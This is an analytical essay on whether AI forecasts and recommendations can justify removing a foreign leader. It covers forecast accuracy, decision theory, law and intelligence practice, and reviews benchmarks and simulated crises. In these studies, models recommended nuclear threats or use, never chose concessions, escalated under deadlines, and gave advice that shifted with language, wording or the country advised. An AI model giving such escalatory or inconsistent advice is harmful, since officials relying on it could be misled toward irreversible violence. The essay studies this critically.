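ForecastBench and similar contests mostly score yes-or-no answers, so AI's parity with superforecasters there is weak evidence about how well it forecasts extremes. Merrill and colleagues didn't test wars, but a war that escalates and then stops at a ceasefire follows the same pattern as the series they tested. If their result applies to wars, a capable model might greatly exaggerate the worst case. It could then overstate the danger of removing a leader, if it predicts spiraling retaliation, or of leaving the leader in place, if it predicts that the existing war will keep growing.

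Models also made the opposite mistake in the game, underestimating the chance of a collapse. Lee and colleagues report that when models forecast civilisations' treasuries 180 or more turns ahead, about half the outcomes fell below the models' 10th percentile, when only a tenth should have. A model that extrapolates a regime's stability in the same way could miss its collapse.

### How much carries over to leader removal

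Repeating Vivalt's test with leader removals would take far too long, because Jones and Olken's data contain only about two armed attempts on national leaders a year and developers replace their AI models within months. If one AI system predicted that killing a leader raises the chance of democracy by 3 percentage points on average and another predicted 23, even the 130 years of attempts in that data would not show which was right.

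The lack of randomisation also makes forecasts harder to test, because a test needs correct answers to compare them with. For leader removal, the available estimates may suffer from selection bias, and a model with the same bias could score perfectly. In the earlier example of 1,000 invented groups, a researcher who took the misleading 18-point gap as the correct answer would score a model that made the same mistake above one that avoided it.

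Experiments also rarely involve opponents. A shopper who sees a new price has no reason to make the economist's forecast fail, and seldom affects what other shoppers do. By contrast, the outcome of a leader's death depends on how successors, deputies and foreign sponsors respond. Judging such people is a known weakness of AI forecasters. In *Evaluating strategic reasoning in forecasting agents*, expert human forecasters found that the leading systems' main strategic errors were in judging the incentives of political and business leaders and whether they would carry out their stated plans. Chen and colleagues' model did worst on ethnic loyalties and social norms, which also matter in many insurgencies.

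Some findings probably carry over to leader removal. The weaknesses are more likely to than the strengths, because nothing about leader removal would make it easier for a model to distinguish a trend from a turning point, or an attitude from an action. Vivalt's results on uncertainty may carry over in part. If a model gives a much wider interval for one removal than for another, that is some reason to think the first is harder to predict. There is less reason to trust the width itself, because the models learned about economics from a field with many randomised trials, and no such evidence exists for killing leaders.

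Human experts have no scored record on this question either, so none of this is a reason to prefer their effect forecasts by default. Vivalt argues that where no experiment exists, an AI forecast only needs to beat the human judgement people would otherwise rely on. AI forecasts now look likely to do that for economic programmes, but nobody has the data to make the comparison for leader removal.

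## When a forecast justifies a recommendation to act

Suppose an AI system tells the official that removing the leader would raise the chance of peace from 20% to 30%, and advises going ahead. The argument behind that advice has five premises:

1. The effect forecast is accurate enough for this decision.
2. The outcomes considered include all those that matter.
3. The values placed on those outcomes are right.
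4. The advice follows from the forecast, and not from how someone put the question.
5. The official should take the action with the best expected result.

Only the first is mainly about forecasting skill. A system with a perfect record could still give bad advice if any of the others is false.

### How accurate is accurate enough

A 10-point gain looks like a good reason to act until the official considers the risk of a wider war. Suppose such a war would cost ten times what peace is worth. If peace counts as 1, the expected net value of removal is:

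0.10 × 1 − *r* × 10

Here *r* is the amount that removal adds to the probability of a wider war. The result is positive only if *r* is below 0.01, or 1 percentage point. It is therefore positive if removal raises the risk from 2% to 2.5%, but if the risk rises from 2% to 4%, the expected loss is 0.20, twice the expected gain.

The official therefore needs to estimate a small risk to within a fraction of a percentage point, and the historical record has far too few cases for that. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in risk from 2% to 3%, researchers would need about 3,800 removals and as many comparable cases without a removal. Jones and Olken had only 59 killings to study. An AI system that learned from the same record has no obvious way to estimate the risk much more precisely.

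Someone defending the advice can reply that a decision doesn't require that much precision. Expected value depends on the average of the possibilities, so an official who thinks the added risk could be anything from −1 to 2 points, with an average of 0.5, should use 0.5. Holding back also relies on a forecast that the added risk is above 1 point, and the evidence for that forecast is no better.

The answer is correct, but it depends mostly on the official's starting assumptions. An assumed average of 0.5 favours removal, while an assumed average of 1.5 rules it out, and the data can't show which is right. The answer also holds only if errors are as likely to count against removal as in its favour, which is no longer true once someone has picked removal because it looked best.

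### Why the best-looking option disappoints

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that people who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate is unbiased. Suppose three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates will average 0.85, but the option chosen will still be worth zero. This happens because choosing the highest estimate tends to select an option whose value was overestimated.

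The problem shrinks when the options really differ. The table uses figures from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their original article, which had understated the problem. At a separation of 1.0, for example, the original article put the disappointment at only 0.22.

| Gap between the options' true values | Average disappointment | Chance of picking the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
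| 1.0 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2.0 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3.0 | 0.07 | 98% |

The problem grows with the number of options. AI makes it easy to compare many options, so an official might ask a system to assess ten ways of ending the war. If none of them has any effect and each estimate is typically off by 10 points, the highest estimate will still show an increase in the chance of peace of about 15 points, on average. With thirty options, it will show about 20. Asking ten independent systems about one action and believing the most encouraging answer would produce the same error.

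The usual remedy is to move each estimate toward the average for actions of its kind, and to move noisy estimates further. According to *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, Smith and Winkler used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which makes this adjustment. Suppose the true effects of such actions vary around zero with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the estimates have errors of 10 points. The official should then keep only a fifth of any estimate, since 5² / (5² + 10²) = 0.2. The 10-point gain becomes 2 points, and removal is worthwhile only if it adds less than 0.2 points to the risk of a wider war.

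The top-ranked option is still the best bet among the actions considered if all the estimates are equally noisy. The error matters most when the official compares that option with doing nothing. If ten useless actions have noisy estimates, at least one will almost always look better than doing nothing.

### Outcomes nobody asked about

If the official asks only about peace, the calculation leaves out the risk of a wider war. If that added risk is 2 points, omitting it makes an expected loss of 0.10 look like a gain of 0.10.

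The official can easily think of a wider war as a possible result, but might not think to ask whether the leader was the only person who could make a peace deal last, or whether other governments would treat the killing as a precedent. An AI system may raise such possibilities unprompted, but there is no way to know that the list is complete.

Like an AI, a human adviser cannot list every consequence of removing a leader, and leaving the leader in place also has unforeseen consequences. If nobody can tell which option's unforeseen consequences would be worse, they give no reason to prefer either option.

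That reply would work if people left things out at random. But a question about removing a leader usually mentions the intended benefit, so forecasters consider it from the start, while they consider a harm only if somebody thinks of it. The official can partly correct for this by asking how each option, including not acting, could go badly before asking for any probabilities.

### What the outcomes are worth

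The ten-to-one cost of a wider war is a value judgement. The table shows how much the answer depends on it.

| Cost of a wider war, compared with the value of peace | Largest acceptable added risk if removal adds 10 points to the chance of peace | The same if it adds 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 2 points | 0.4 points |
| 10 times | 1 point | 0.2 points |
| 100 times | 0.1 points | 0.02 points |
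| 1,000 times | 0.01 points | 0.002 points |

The bottom row is plausible, because the largest wars have killed thousands of times as many people as the median war. Two officials could agree that removal adds 10 points to the chance of peace and half a point to the risk of a wider war, and still disagree about what to do. If one thinks a wider war would be 5 times as bad as peace would be good, and the other thinks it would be 100 times as bad, the first would go ahead and the second would not, though neither would have made a factual mistake. They might also disagree about how much weight to give foreign civilians, or about whether a peace that leaves a brutal government in place should count in full.

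If an AI system replies only "go ahead", officials can't see how these questions were settled. Generals and diplomats also give advice this way, but a system can at least be required to state the weight it gives each outcome. Doing so changes its role. The most useful answer would be "removal is worthwhile if you think it adds less than 1 percentage point to the risk of a wider war", which leaves the recommendation to the official.

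### How language models advise in crises

Governments already use AI to compare military options. In this year's Iran war, US commanders had the Maven Smart System, which recommends targets and ranks courses of action before an officer decides, according to Vision of Humanity, a website run by the Institute for Economics and Peace.

If a system's advice followed from its forecast, the advice would change when the facts changed, but not when only the wording changed. Researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI have run two large tests relevant to this. The first, *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025), used 400 expert-written scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances, each with two or three possible responses. Swapping the countries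 involved produced 66,473 questions, which the researchers put to seven models from 2024.

Two ministries could get opposite advice about the same crisis if they used different models. CSIS's *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark*, an online summary of the results, reports that when the options were to use force or not, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose force about 17% of the time and a small Llama model about 45%. Even two sizes of the same Llama model differed by 26 percentage points when there were three options.

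Some of the intervention questions resembled the official's. In one, a weaker country's reforms threaten foreign businesses, and the choices are to stay out, to act covertly against its government or to act openly. Across the three-option questions, all seven models recommended some form of intervention more often than none. GPT-4o recommended staying out most often, 28.6% of the time. These figures also include disaster relief and humanitarian aid, so they don't show how often a model would support toppling a government.

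Models also chose the strongest intervention less often when the list of options included a middle one. This can be sensible, since the middle option may be the best. But if an official asks only whether to remove a leader or do nothing, a model may recommend removal when it would not have done so if the question had also mentioned sanctions.

The models' advice also varied with the country receiving it. In two-option questions, three of the seven models recommended force more than half the time when advising the United States or the United Kingdom, but none did when advising China, India or Russia. The pattern was much the same among the scenarios that all five countries shared.

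For the second test, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight newer models every question five times, shuffling the options each time, and collected about 380,000 responses. In crises where nuclear-armed states could escalate, the share of answers recommending a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Every model recommended actual nuclear use less than 2% of the time.

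The clearest evidence of instability comes from asking a model the same question repeatedly. A model's five answers all agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. On 24% of the escalation questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who asked only once would not know that the model might answer differently the next time.

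Other differences are harder to judge. Models recommended nuclear options 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States, but real states have different nuclear doctrines, so some of that gap may be appropriate. Three of the eight models recommended nuclear options more often, by 4 to 8 percentage points, when the prompt also described a threat to the state's survival and raised the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike. A threat to survival is relevant to the decision, so that increase isn't purely an effect of wording either.

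### Twenty-one simulated nuclear crises

A simulated crisis can show how a model behaves as events develop, which multiple-choice questions can't. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each model played each of the other two six times and a copy of itself once. Every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

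At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and 76% of the games included threats of strategic nuclear attack. Eight of the available actions were concessions, but no model chose any of them, even when losing.

| Model | Games with tactical nuclear use | Games with strategic nuclear threats | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
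|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

Models reached all-out war three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases, a rule that simulated accidents turned a lesser action by GPT-5.2 into all-out war.

Of the models, GPT-5.2 changed its behavior most when games had a deadline. It rarely used nuclear weapons in games without one and lost every such game against another model, but it used them in every game with a deadline and won most of those. An official who had tested it only without a deadline would have thought it cautious.

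These results are weak evidence about advice to real governments. The models played leaders in a contest with a winner, and no leader had to answer to voters or allies. The games with deadlines used different scenarios from the open-ended games, so other features of those scenarios could explain part of the change. A deadline also changes the incentives, because a losing side has no later chance to recover. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) reports a separate set of 320 games. War broke out in 65% of ordinary games but in all of those where the models knew that play would stop after ten rounds. Game theory would predict more conflict when players know when the game will end. Letting the models communicate cut the rate of war to 42.5%.

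The deadline effect still matters for leader removal, because such proposals often come with a warning that the chance will soon pass. In Payne's scenarios about a rising power, the prompt included a warning that the opportunity might not come again, and the models cited it as a reason to press ahead. An official should check whether such a warning is true before giving it to a model.

### The same facts in another language

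*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) came closer to separating the advice from the forecast. Nine models advised a country on the last move of a game in which only that country had nuclear weapons. Touchent told the models that launching the weapons would win the game immediately and that the enemy could not retaliate. Touchent ran the same prompt in four languages, 30 times for each combination of model, language and scenario.

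When the two sides were evenly matched, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 93% of runs in English and 17% in Japanese. When its side was already winning comfortably, the rates were 40% and 0%. The prompt fixed the consequences, so different forecasts can't easily explain the gap between the languages. In Japanese, the model more often mentioned the deaths a launch would cause, which were not in the prompt. The language seems to have changed how the model weighed the outcomes.

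Five of the nine models recommended a launch in most runs, and their rates hardly changed with the language. The prompt presented the task as an academic game and told the models that their leaders expected to win, so the launch rates themselves are a poor guide to what the models would recommend to a government.

Models don't always favour escalation. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) found that models took more risks in geopolitical scenarios when the choices were described as losses, but picked the most escalatory option only once in more than 700 decisions.

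In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) argue that findings like these don't justify restricting the technology, because users can easily control it. They had a small model play eight countries over 14 simulated days. Turning down the setting that controls how random its answers are reduced their measure of escalation by 48%, and asking the model to think about ways to de-escalate reduced the measure by 57%.

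Adding fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800 cut escalation by more than half. That helps anyone who wants calmer advice, but it is also further evidence that the advice depends on the prompt. An official who wanted support for a strike could presumably find wording that increases escalation. Elbaum and Panter also did not measure whether the countries that escalated less achieved their aims, so the calmer advice may not have been better.

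A better defence is that a model's recommendations are easier to check than a person's. An official can put the same question to a model a hundred times, in several languages, with the countries swapped and the options reordered, and discard any recommendation that isn't consistent across these versions. This test works less well on a human adviser, who would remember their first answer.

The official can also test whether the advice follows from the forecast by giving the model different forecasts. With the values in the earlier example, the model should recommend removal if told that it adds half a percentage point to the risk of a wider war, but not if told that it adds 2 points. The two CSIS benchmarks recorded choices and not probabilities, so they can't show how often models would pass this test.

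### Moral and legal limits

Even if the first four premises hold, many people deny that an official should always choose the action with the best expected result, because they think killing someone can be wrong even when it would do more good than harm. Otherwise, the same reasoning could justify murdering a popular peace campaigner if public outrage at the death would end the war. On this view, besides forecasting that removing a leader would help, the official must show that the government is permitted to kill that leader, for example because the leader is directing attacks.

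The law sets similar limits, with no exception for a favourable forecast. The UN Charter forbids states to use force against one another except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation. The laws of war allow attacks on military commanders, but on civilians only while they take a direct part in the fighting. A head of state who commands the army may therefore be a lawful target in a war that has already begun, while a purely civilian leader may not be. Even when the target is lawful, the expected harm to other civilians must not be excessive. In the United States, a 1981 executive order repeated an earlier ban on assassination by government employees but didn't define assassination, and government lawyers have argued that the ban doesn't cover killings in war or self-defence.

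Consequentialists can reply that rigid limits would sometimes require a government to let thousands die, and many people who believe in such limits allow exceptions to prevent a catastrophe. But consequentialists also have a reason to keep the limits. A norm against killing foreign leaders protects the official's own leaders, and each breach makes the next one easier. This harm is spread over many years and countries, so a forecast about one insurgency would probably not include it.

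One workable compromise is to rule out unlawful options first, then compare the expected results of the rest. A forecast could then count against a lawful action but never justify an unlawful one. Capturing a person avoids the objection to killing, but doing so on foreign soil without that state's consent still violates the UN Charter unless an exception applies.

### What waiting is worth

A government that waits a month can usually still act, but it can't undo a leader's death. Waiting therefore has a value that a simple comparison of expected results leaves out.

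Suppose again that removal adds 10 points to the chance of peace, and that it is equally likely to add nothing or 1.6 points to the risk of a wider war, depending on whether a foreign sponsor has promised to respond. The average added risk is 0.8 points. If a wider war is ten times as bad as peace is good, acting now has an expected value of 0.10 − 0.08 = 0.02. If the official will learn from intelligence due next month what the sponsor promised, waiting and acting only if there was no promise has an expected value of 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05. Acting now would be better only if the delay cut the gain from removal from 10 points to below 4.

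Waiting helps only if the government could learn something that would change its decision. If next month's intelligence will be as ambiguous as this month's, the government gains nothing by waiting. Leaving a leader in power can also have irreversible results, such as an invasion or a massacre, and the government may not get another chance to act. An AI system that compares only acting now with never acting will tend to undervalue waiting. The official can correct this by adding "wait a month" as an option and asking what the government would know by then.

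### When several governments could act

Several governments may be hostile to the same leader, and only one of them has to decide to act against that leader for the action to happen. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, showed that this makes harmful actions too likely even if every government means well. Each government estimates the value of the action with some random error, and the one that overestimates it most goes ahead.

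Let *p* be the chance that a single government mistakes a harmful action for a beneficial one. If *N* governments judge independently, the chance that at least one acts is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

If the harm is as large as the typical error in the estimates, *p* is about 16%. The chance of a mistaken removal is then about 16% with one government and about 50% with four.

If the governments all consult the same AI model, their errors are no longer independent, and the chance that at least one is misled falls back toward 16%. But when the model is wrong, all of them will be wrong, so none will warn the others.

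Bostrom and colleagues suggest that each government should share what it knows and act only if its estimate of the action's value is well above zero. In their example, the right threshold is zero for a single decision maker, half the typical error for two, and the full typical error for four. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, also recommends deferring to existing laws and customs where doing so would solve the problem. This gives even a committed consequentialist a reason to respect the legal limits on force.

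Requiring everyone's consent creates the opposite bias, toward inaction. Bostrom and colleagues see this bias in the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. If each member independently had a 16% chance of wrongly opposing a beneficial action, at least one would block it 58% of the time, even if all five cared only about the common good.

The essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that history is full of people who were right to act alone, such as Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Holocaust. It quotes Bostrom and colleagues' admission that it is unclear from the historical record whether more conformity would have done good overall. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) helps explain why. Markets, courts and treaties often catch individual mistakes before they do much damage, so the curse matters most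 where such safeguards are weak or where a rare disaster could be very large. Killing a foreign leader can start a war, and no institution can undo the killing, so the warning against acting alone applies more strongly here than to most of the essay's examples.

The model also assumes that everyone wants the same thing. A government at war with the leader cares more about its own people than about refugees in a neighboring country, so it may act even when it has correctly estimated the total harm. Better forecasts would not stop it.

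### Victims of inaction and doubts about human advisers

Supporters of acting can argue that these objections make it too easy to do nothing while people die. If the insurgency kills 500 people a month, and removing the leader would add 10 percentage points to the chance that the fighting stops at once, each month of delay leads to 50 more deaths on average. An official who holds back should acknowledge those deaths as a consequence of the decision. The figure is 50 rather than 500 because in most cases the official's choice would not change whether the fighting stopped.

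They can also say that every doubt about AI applies to people. Generals overrate the plan they have picked from a list, forget outcomes nobody asked about and seldom state their values. The experts Tetlock questioned about the Soviet Union gave answers that matched their politics. Jensen and colleagues collected no human answers to their nuclear questions, so the 43% agreement between runs doesn't show that models are less consistent than people would be. However, Payne describes an earlier study by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models that are now long out of date were significantly more aggressive than national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

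The comparison with human advisers is a good argument against a double standard, but it doesn't support removal. If neither the human nor the AI can estimate the risk of a wider war to within a few percentage points, the official has two weak reasons to act, and both may have the same flaws if the advisers learned from the same history.

### What each side would accept

A supporter of AI advice could reasonably act on a recommendation if the action is lawful, the expected gain remains positive after moving the estimate toward the average, and the system's record is at least as good as the available human advisers'. By the same standard, the supporter should also accept advice not to act, because trusting the system only when it recommends a strike means choosing the most encouraging estimate.

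A sceptic would want more before agreeing to an irreversible action:

- The whole plausible range for the added risk of a wider war, and not only its average, lies below the break-even point.
- The recommendation survives rewording, translation, repeated runs and a longer list of options.
- Waiting would reveal little that could change the decision.
- Allies with access to the same intelligence, using different advisers, reach the same conclusion.
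- The system has passed tests for the failures that CSIS's *AI and the Future of Conflict* lists as dangerous in a crisis, which include overconfidence, misreading an adversary's intentions, recommending force too early and unstable answers under time pressure.

Supporters and sceptics come closest to agreeing about attacks on an insurgent commander in a war already under way, where the law permits the attack and no foreign sponsor is likely to respond. The risk of a wider war may then be small enough that even a rough forecast of the benefit could decide whether to attack. They disagree most about removing a foreign head of state. A supporter could still recommend removal based on an average, but a sceptic would refuse because the existing evidence can't show that it would raise the risk of a wider war by less than 1 percentage point.

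## How to tell decision makers what is uncertain

Supporters and sceptics of AI advice both need to know how good the evidence behind a forecast is, and they can't judge that from a probability alone. For example, an official who is told that an insurgency has a 50% chance of ending this year can't tell whether the system has detailed evidence that points equally in both directions or has almost no information about the conflict.

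### Likelihood and confidence

Intelligence agencies therefore try to report both likelihood, which is how probable an outcome is, and confidence, which is how good the basis for that estimate is. *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2017) describes a case of high likelihood but low confidence. In 2007 the CIA's director, Michael Hayden, briefed President George W. Bush on a suspected nuclear reactor in Syria. Hayden had almost no doubt that it belonged to a weapons programme, but the CIA couldn't find the programme's other parts, so he gave the judgement "low confidence". Bush decided not to strike because his policy required an imminent threat, which was hard to show with a low-confidence estimate.

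A paper from the US National Intelligence University, written in 2019 and released in 2024, calls a similar combination nonsensical. In its example, analysts write that one country will "almost certainly" invade another tomorrow, but that they have low confidence in this judgment. That sounds absurd because only specific evidence could justify near certainty about an invasion tomorrow. In other cases, a base rate can justify near certainty. A doctor can be almost sure that a patient doesn't have a rare disease before running any tests. Similarly, an AI system could say that a regime will very likely outlive its ruler because most regimes do, while knowing very little about that regime.

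Friedman and Zeckhauser think "confidence" is too vague a word, and split it into three questions:

- How much of the estimate rests on evidence about this case, and how much on prior assumptions?
- How far apart are the estimates that reasonable people could hold?
- How much could the estimate change if analysts kept investigating?

The answers can differ. Any estimate of the chance of a war between the United States and China by 2030 is speculative and open to dispute, but another month of study would probably not change it much. The third question matters most to an official deciding whether to wait. In autumn 2010, CIA officials told President Barack Obama that Osama bin Laden might be living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, and he asked them to find out more. By the following spring they had run out of ways to learn more, and every week of delay increased the risk that the people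 inside would leave.

Friedman and Zeckhauser tested whether officials can use these distinctions. They gave 223 students at the US National War College, mostly mid-career officers, three invented decisions, such as whether to raid a compound where rebels might be holding hostages. They varied the probability (60% or 75% in the hostage case) and the answers to the three questions. The probability and all three answers affected the officers' ratings. Support for delay averaged more than 5 on a seven-point scale when analysts said their estimate could change, and 4.3 when analysts said it would not change and that they largely agreed. These are sensible reactions, though a survey can't show how the same officers would behave in a real crisis.

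### One phrase, many probabilities

Sherman Kent, a founder of American intelligence analysis, discovered by accident how badly words can convey likelihood. In March 1951 his office warned that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". A few days later, a senior State Department official asked him what odds that meant. Kent answered 65%, he recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), and the official was startled because he had assumed something much lower. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording with him, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

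The problem continued after the Cold War. Harvard Kennedy School reports that Tetlock gave the same range, 20% to 80%, for what experts can mean by "a distinct possibility". He thinks well-known experts benefit from being vague because they have little to gain from giving a number and can lose status if it turns out badly.

Vague wording may have contributed to the failed American-backed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961. According to *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2017), the military chiefs privately put the plan's chance of success at about 30%. They told President John F. Kennedy in a report that it had "a fair chance of success". The general who wrote the report thought readers would take this to mean "not too good", but Kennedy thought the odds were favourable.

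Kent tried to fix this with a table that tied a few phrases to numbers. Some colleagues, whom he called "poets", objected that it gave language a false precision, and he gave up on getting people to agree on a vocabulary. In *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark, a fellow analyst, reported a survey that found general agreement on the meaning of "probable" but much disagreement on other terms.

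US agencies now have an official scale for expressing likelihood. *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence also known as ICD 203, requires analysts who express a likelihood to choose from a fixed set of terms. The ranges assigned to these terms differ from Kent's.

| Phrase | Kent's table | ICD 203 |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 87–99% | 95–99% |
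| Highly probable | 87–99% | 80–95% |
| Probable | 63–87% | 55–80% |
| About even | 40–60% | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 20–40% | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | No separate grade | 5–20% |
| Almost no chance ("almost certainly not" in Kent's table) | 2–12% | 1–5% |

The official scale is too coarse for tail outcomes. Both a 1% and a 5% risk of a wider war count as "almost no chance", yet a difference of one percentage point could determine whether removing a leader is worthwhile.

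Readers may also ignore the scale and rely on what the words mean to them. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015) built scales from the meanings people already attach to the words. Readers understood these better than the official scales of the US National Intelligence Council, British defence intelligence and the UN's climate panel. A simpler remedy is to print the numbers next to the word.

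ICD 203 also forbids analysts from putting a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, because readers had confused the two. The National Intelligence University paper found that the rule did not end the confusion. Agencies still disagreed about what the confidence levels meant, and analysts seemed to choose "moderate" by default.

### What rounding costs

Using words instead of numerical probabilities would do little harm if forecasters couldn't tell a 65% chance from a 75% chance. Friedman, Baker and colleagues tested whether they could, using 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made in Tetlock's tournaments between 2011 and 2015. They rounded each forecast to the middle of the range that a word would cover, then compared the Brier scores before and after rounding. The table shows the median percentage by which the scores worsened.

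| Forecasters | ICD 203's seven terms | Three levels (low, medium, high) | Two levels (likely or not) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained people working alone | 0.6% | 3.6% | 9.9% |
| All forecasters | 0.9% | 7.3% | 22.1% |
| Superforecasters | 1.7% | 54.7% | 141.7% |

Rounding forecasts to the seven official terms reduces accuracy only slightly. The losses are large only with cruder scales, and they are largest for the best forecasters, partly because their scores start close to zero. If a superforecaster gives 98% to something that happens, the score is 0.0004. Rounding that forecast to "likely", with a midpoint of 75%, raises the score to 0.0625.

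This method probably understates how much information is lost by using words, because it assumes that every reader translates a term into exactly the middle of its range. Kennedy did not do that with "a fair chance". Misreading is therefore a stronger reason to use numbers than rounding is. The forecasts also looked only 76 days ahead on average, so the results may not apply to questions about the next few years. If AI systems that now match superforecasters on short-term questions report only "likely" or "unlikely", they probably discard much of what makes their forecasts useful.

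### How people react to numbers

Many analysts worry that numbers make a guess look scientific. The US Defense Intelligence Agency tried giving likelihoods as percentages in 1976, with letters to show confidence in the sources, but by 2015 it was telling its analysts not to.

Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested whether stating probabilities as numbers makes people reckless. They described a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a plan to aid local forces to 208 national security officials and 1,458 people recruited online. Some participants read the probabilities as words and others as percentages. In the online group, support for acting was 0.45 points lower on a seven-point scale among those who read percentages. Among the officials, it was 0.10 points lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

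Another 199 participants in a military education programme read only the hostage case. Average support was 5.3 among those given words and 4.5 among those given numbers, while average willingness to wait for more information was 3.1 with words and 4.1 with numbers. Numbers didn't make any of the groups more willing to act, and they made two of the groups more cautious. This may be because readers took "likely" to mean a higher chance than the 65% that other participants saw. The experiment can't show whether the extra caution led to better decisions.

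When participants made their own estimates, those who used percentages were more overconfident than those who used words, especially if they were already poor forecasters.

Officials are overconfident in either format. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) collected 63,130 estimates from 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners. Statements they gave a 90% chance of being true were true 58% of the time. 96% of the officials would have scored better if they had made every estimate less certain. Two minutes of training significantly reduced their overconfidence.

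These were quick answers to a survey, and finished intelligence may be better. An earlier study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, which Friedman cites, found that the analysts were underconfident. But an official who reads an AI forecast will often compare it with a similarly quick intuition. Friedman also found that officials tend to believe that a statement is true. One precaution is to ask the AI system both whether the insurgency would end and whether it would survive. If the two probabilities don't add up to 100%, the wording of the question has influenced the answer.

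### When a range helps

The debate before the bin Laden raid shows how a range of estimates can confuse decision makers. The head of the CIA team thought there was a 95% chance that bin Laden was in the compound, the agency's deputy director said 60%, and others went as low as 30% or 40%. Obama later complained of "probabilities that disguised uncertainty".

Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, argue that for a decision made today, a range of probabilities is equivalent to a single number. If one urn has 40% red marbles and another has 80%, and you can't tell which is which, your chance of drawing a red marble is 60%. By the same logic, equally credible estimates of 40%, 60%, 80% and 95% are equivalent to their average, 69%. They say Obama instead settled on about 50%, and suggest that he gave too much weight to the low estimates. *The Point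 Of Probabilities* disputes that reading of his words.

Averaging works only if everyone has seen the same evidence. Friedman and Zeckhauser imagine two analysts who both start with a 5% chance of war. One learns of secret arms imports and moves to 30%, and the other learns of unannounced air force exercises and moves to 40%. The average is 35%, but if the two clues are independent, someone who knew both should estimate about 84%. Two language models usually share much of their evidence, so their agreement is a weaker reason to raise an estimate than agreement between analysts with independent evidence.

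A range is still useful to an official who could delay a decision, because a wide range may mean there is a lot left to learn. It is also essential for quantities such as deaths, where an average can hide a possible catastrophe.

### A real judgement about Iran

On 2 March 2026, two days after American and Israeli strikes killed Ali Khamenei, the defence intelligence company Janes published *Iran's government very likely to retain control*. It forecast that the government would very likely keep control of the country's political, ideological and religious institutions "over the next 24–48 hours at least".

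Much of this is good practice. The forecast has a deadline, and Janes supported it with evidence that only three of the 29 people it counted as Khamenei's inner circle or as highly influential clerics were dead. Janes separately expressed "moderate confidence" that the leadership around him was largely intact and would keep functioning. It also named the eight people whose deaths would matter most to a reassessment, including Mojtaba Khamenei, who became supreme leader six days later. Janes admitted that it might not know about every death.

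The likelihood is harder to use. On the ICD 203 scale, "very likely" would mean 80% to 95%. Even 95% is alarming for a two-day forecast, because a government with a 5% chance of losing control every two days would have only a 46% chance of lasting a month. Janes may have meant closer to 99%, but a reader can't tell. Someone who remembers only "very likely to retain control" could also mistake a two-day forecast for a judgement about the whole war.

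Some of the report's other predictions give no likelihood, such as its claim that pro-government demonstrations "will not contribute to domestic instability". Like most event forecasts, the report also doesn't estimate how much Khamenei's death changed the government's chances of keeping control. The government did keep control, but getting such a short-term, safe forecast right is weak evidence of the forecaster's skill.

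### When the forecaster is a language model

How well a language model's stated confidence matches its accuracy depends on the subject. The match was good on economics experiments for most of the models in Vivalt's study, but models forecasting far ahead in Freeciv were badly overconfident. No comparable test exists for leader removal, so we don't know how often a model's "high confidence" forecasts on that subject are right. Asking the model again doesn't solve this, since Chen and colleagues found that a model can give the same wrong answer nearly every time.

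Mark Steyvers and colleagues found in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025) that people overestimated the accuracy of language models' answers when they read the models' usual explanations. Longer explanations increased trust even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the explanations to reflect the model's confidence, people became better at judging which answers were right.

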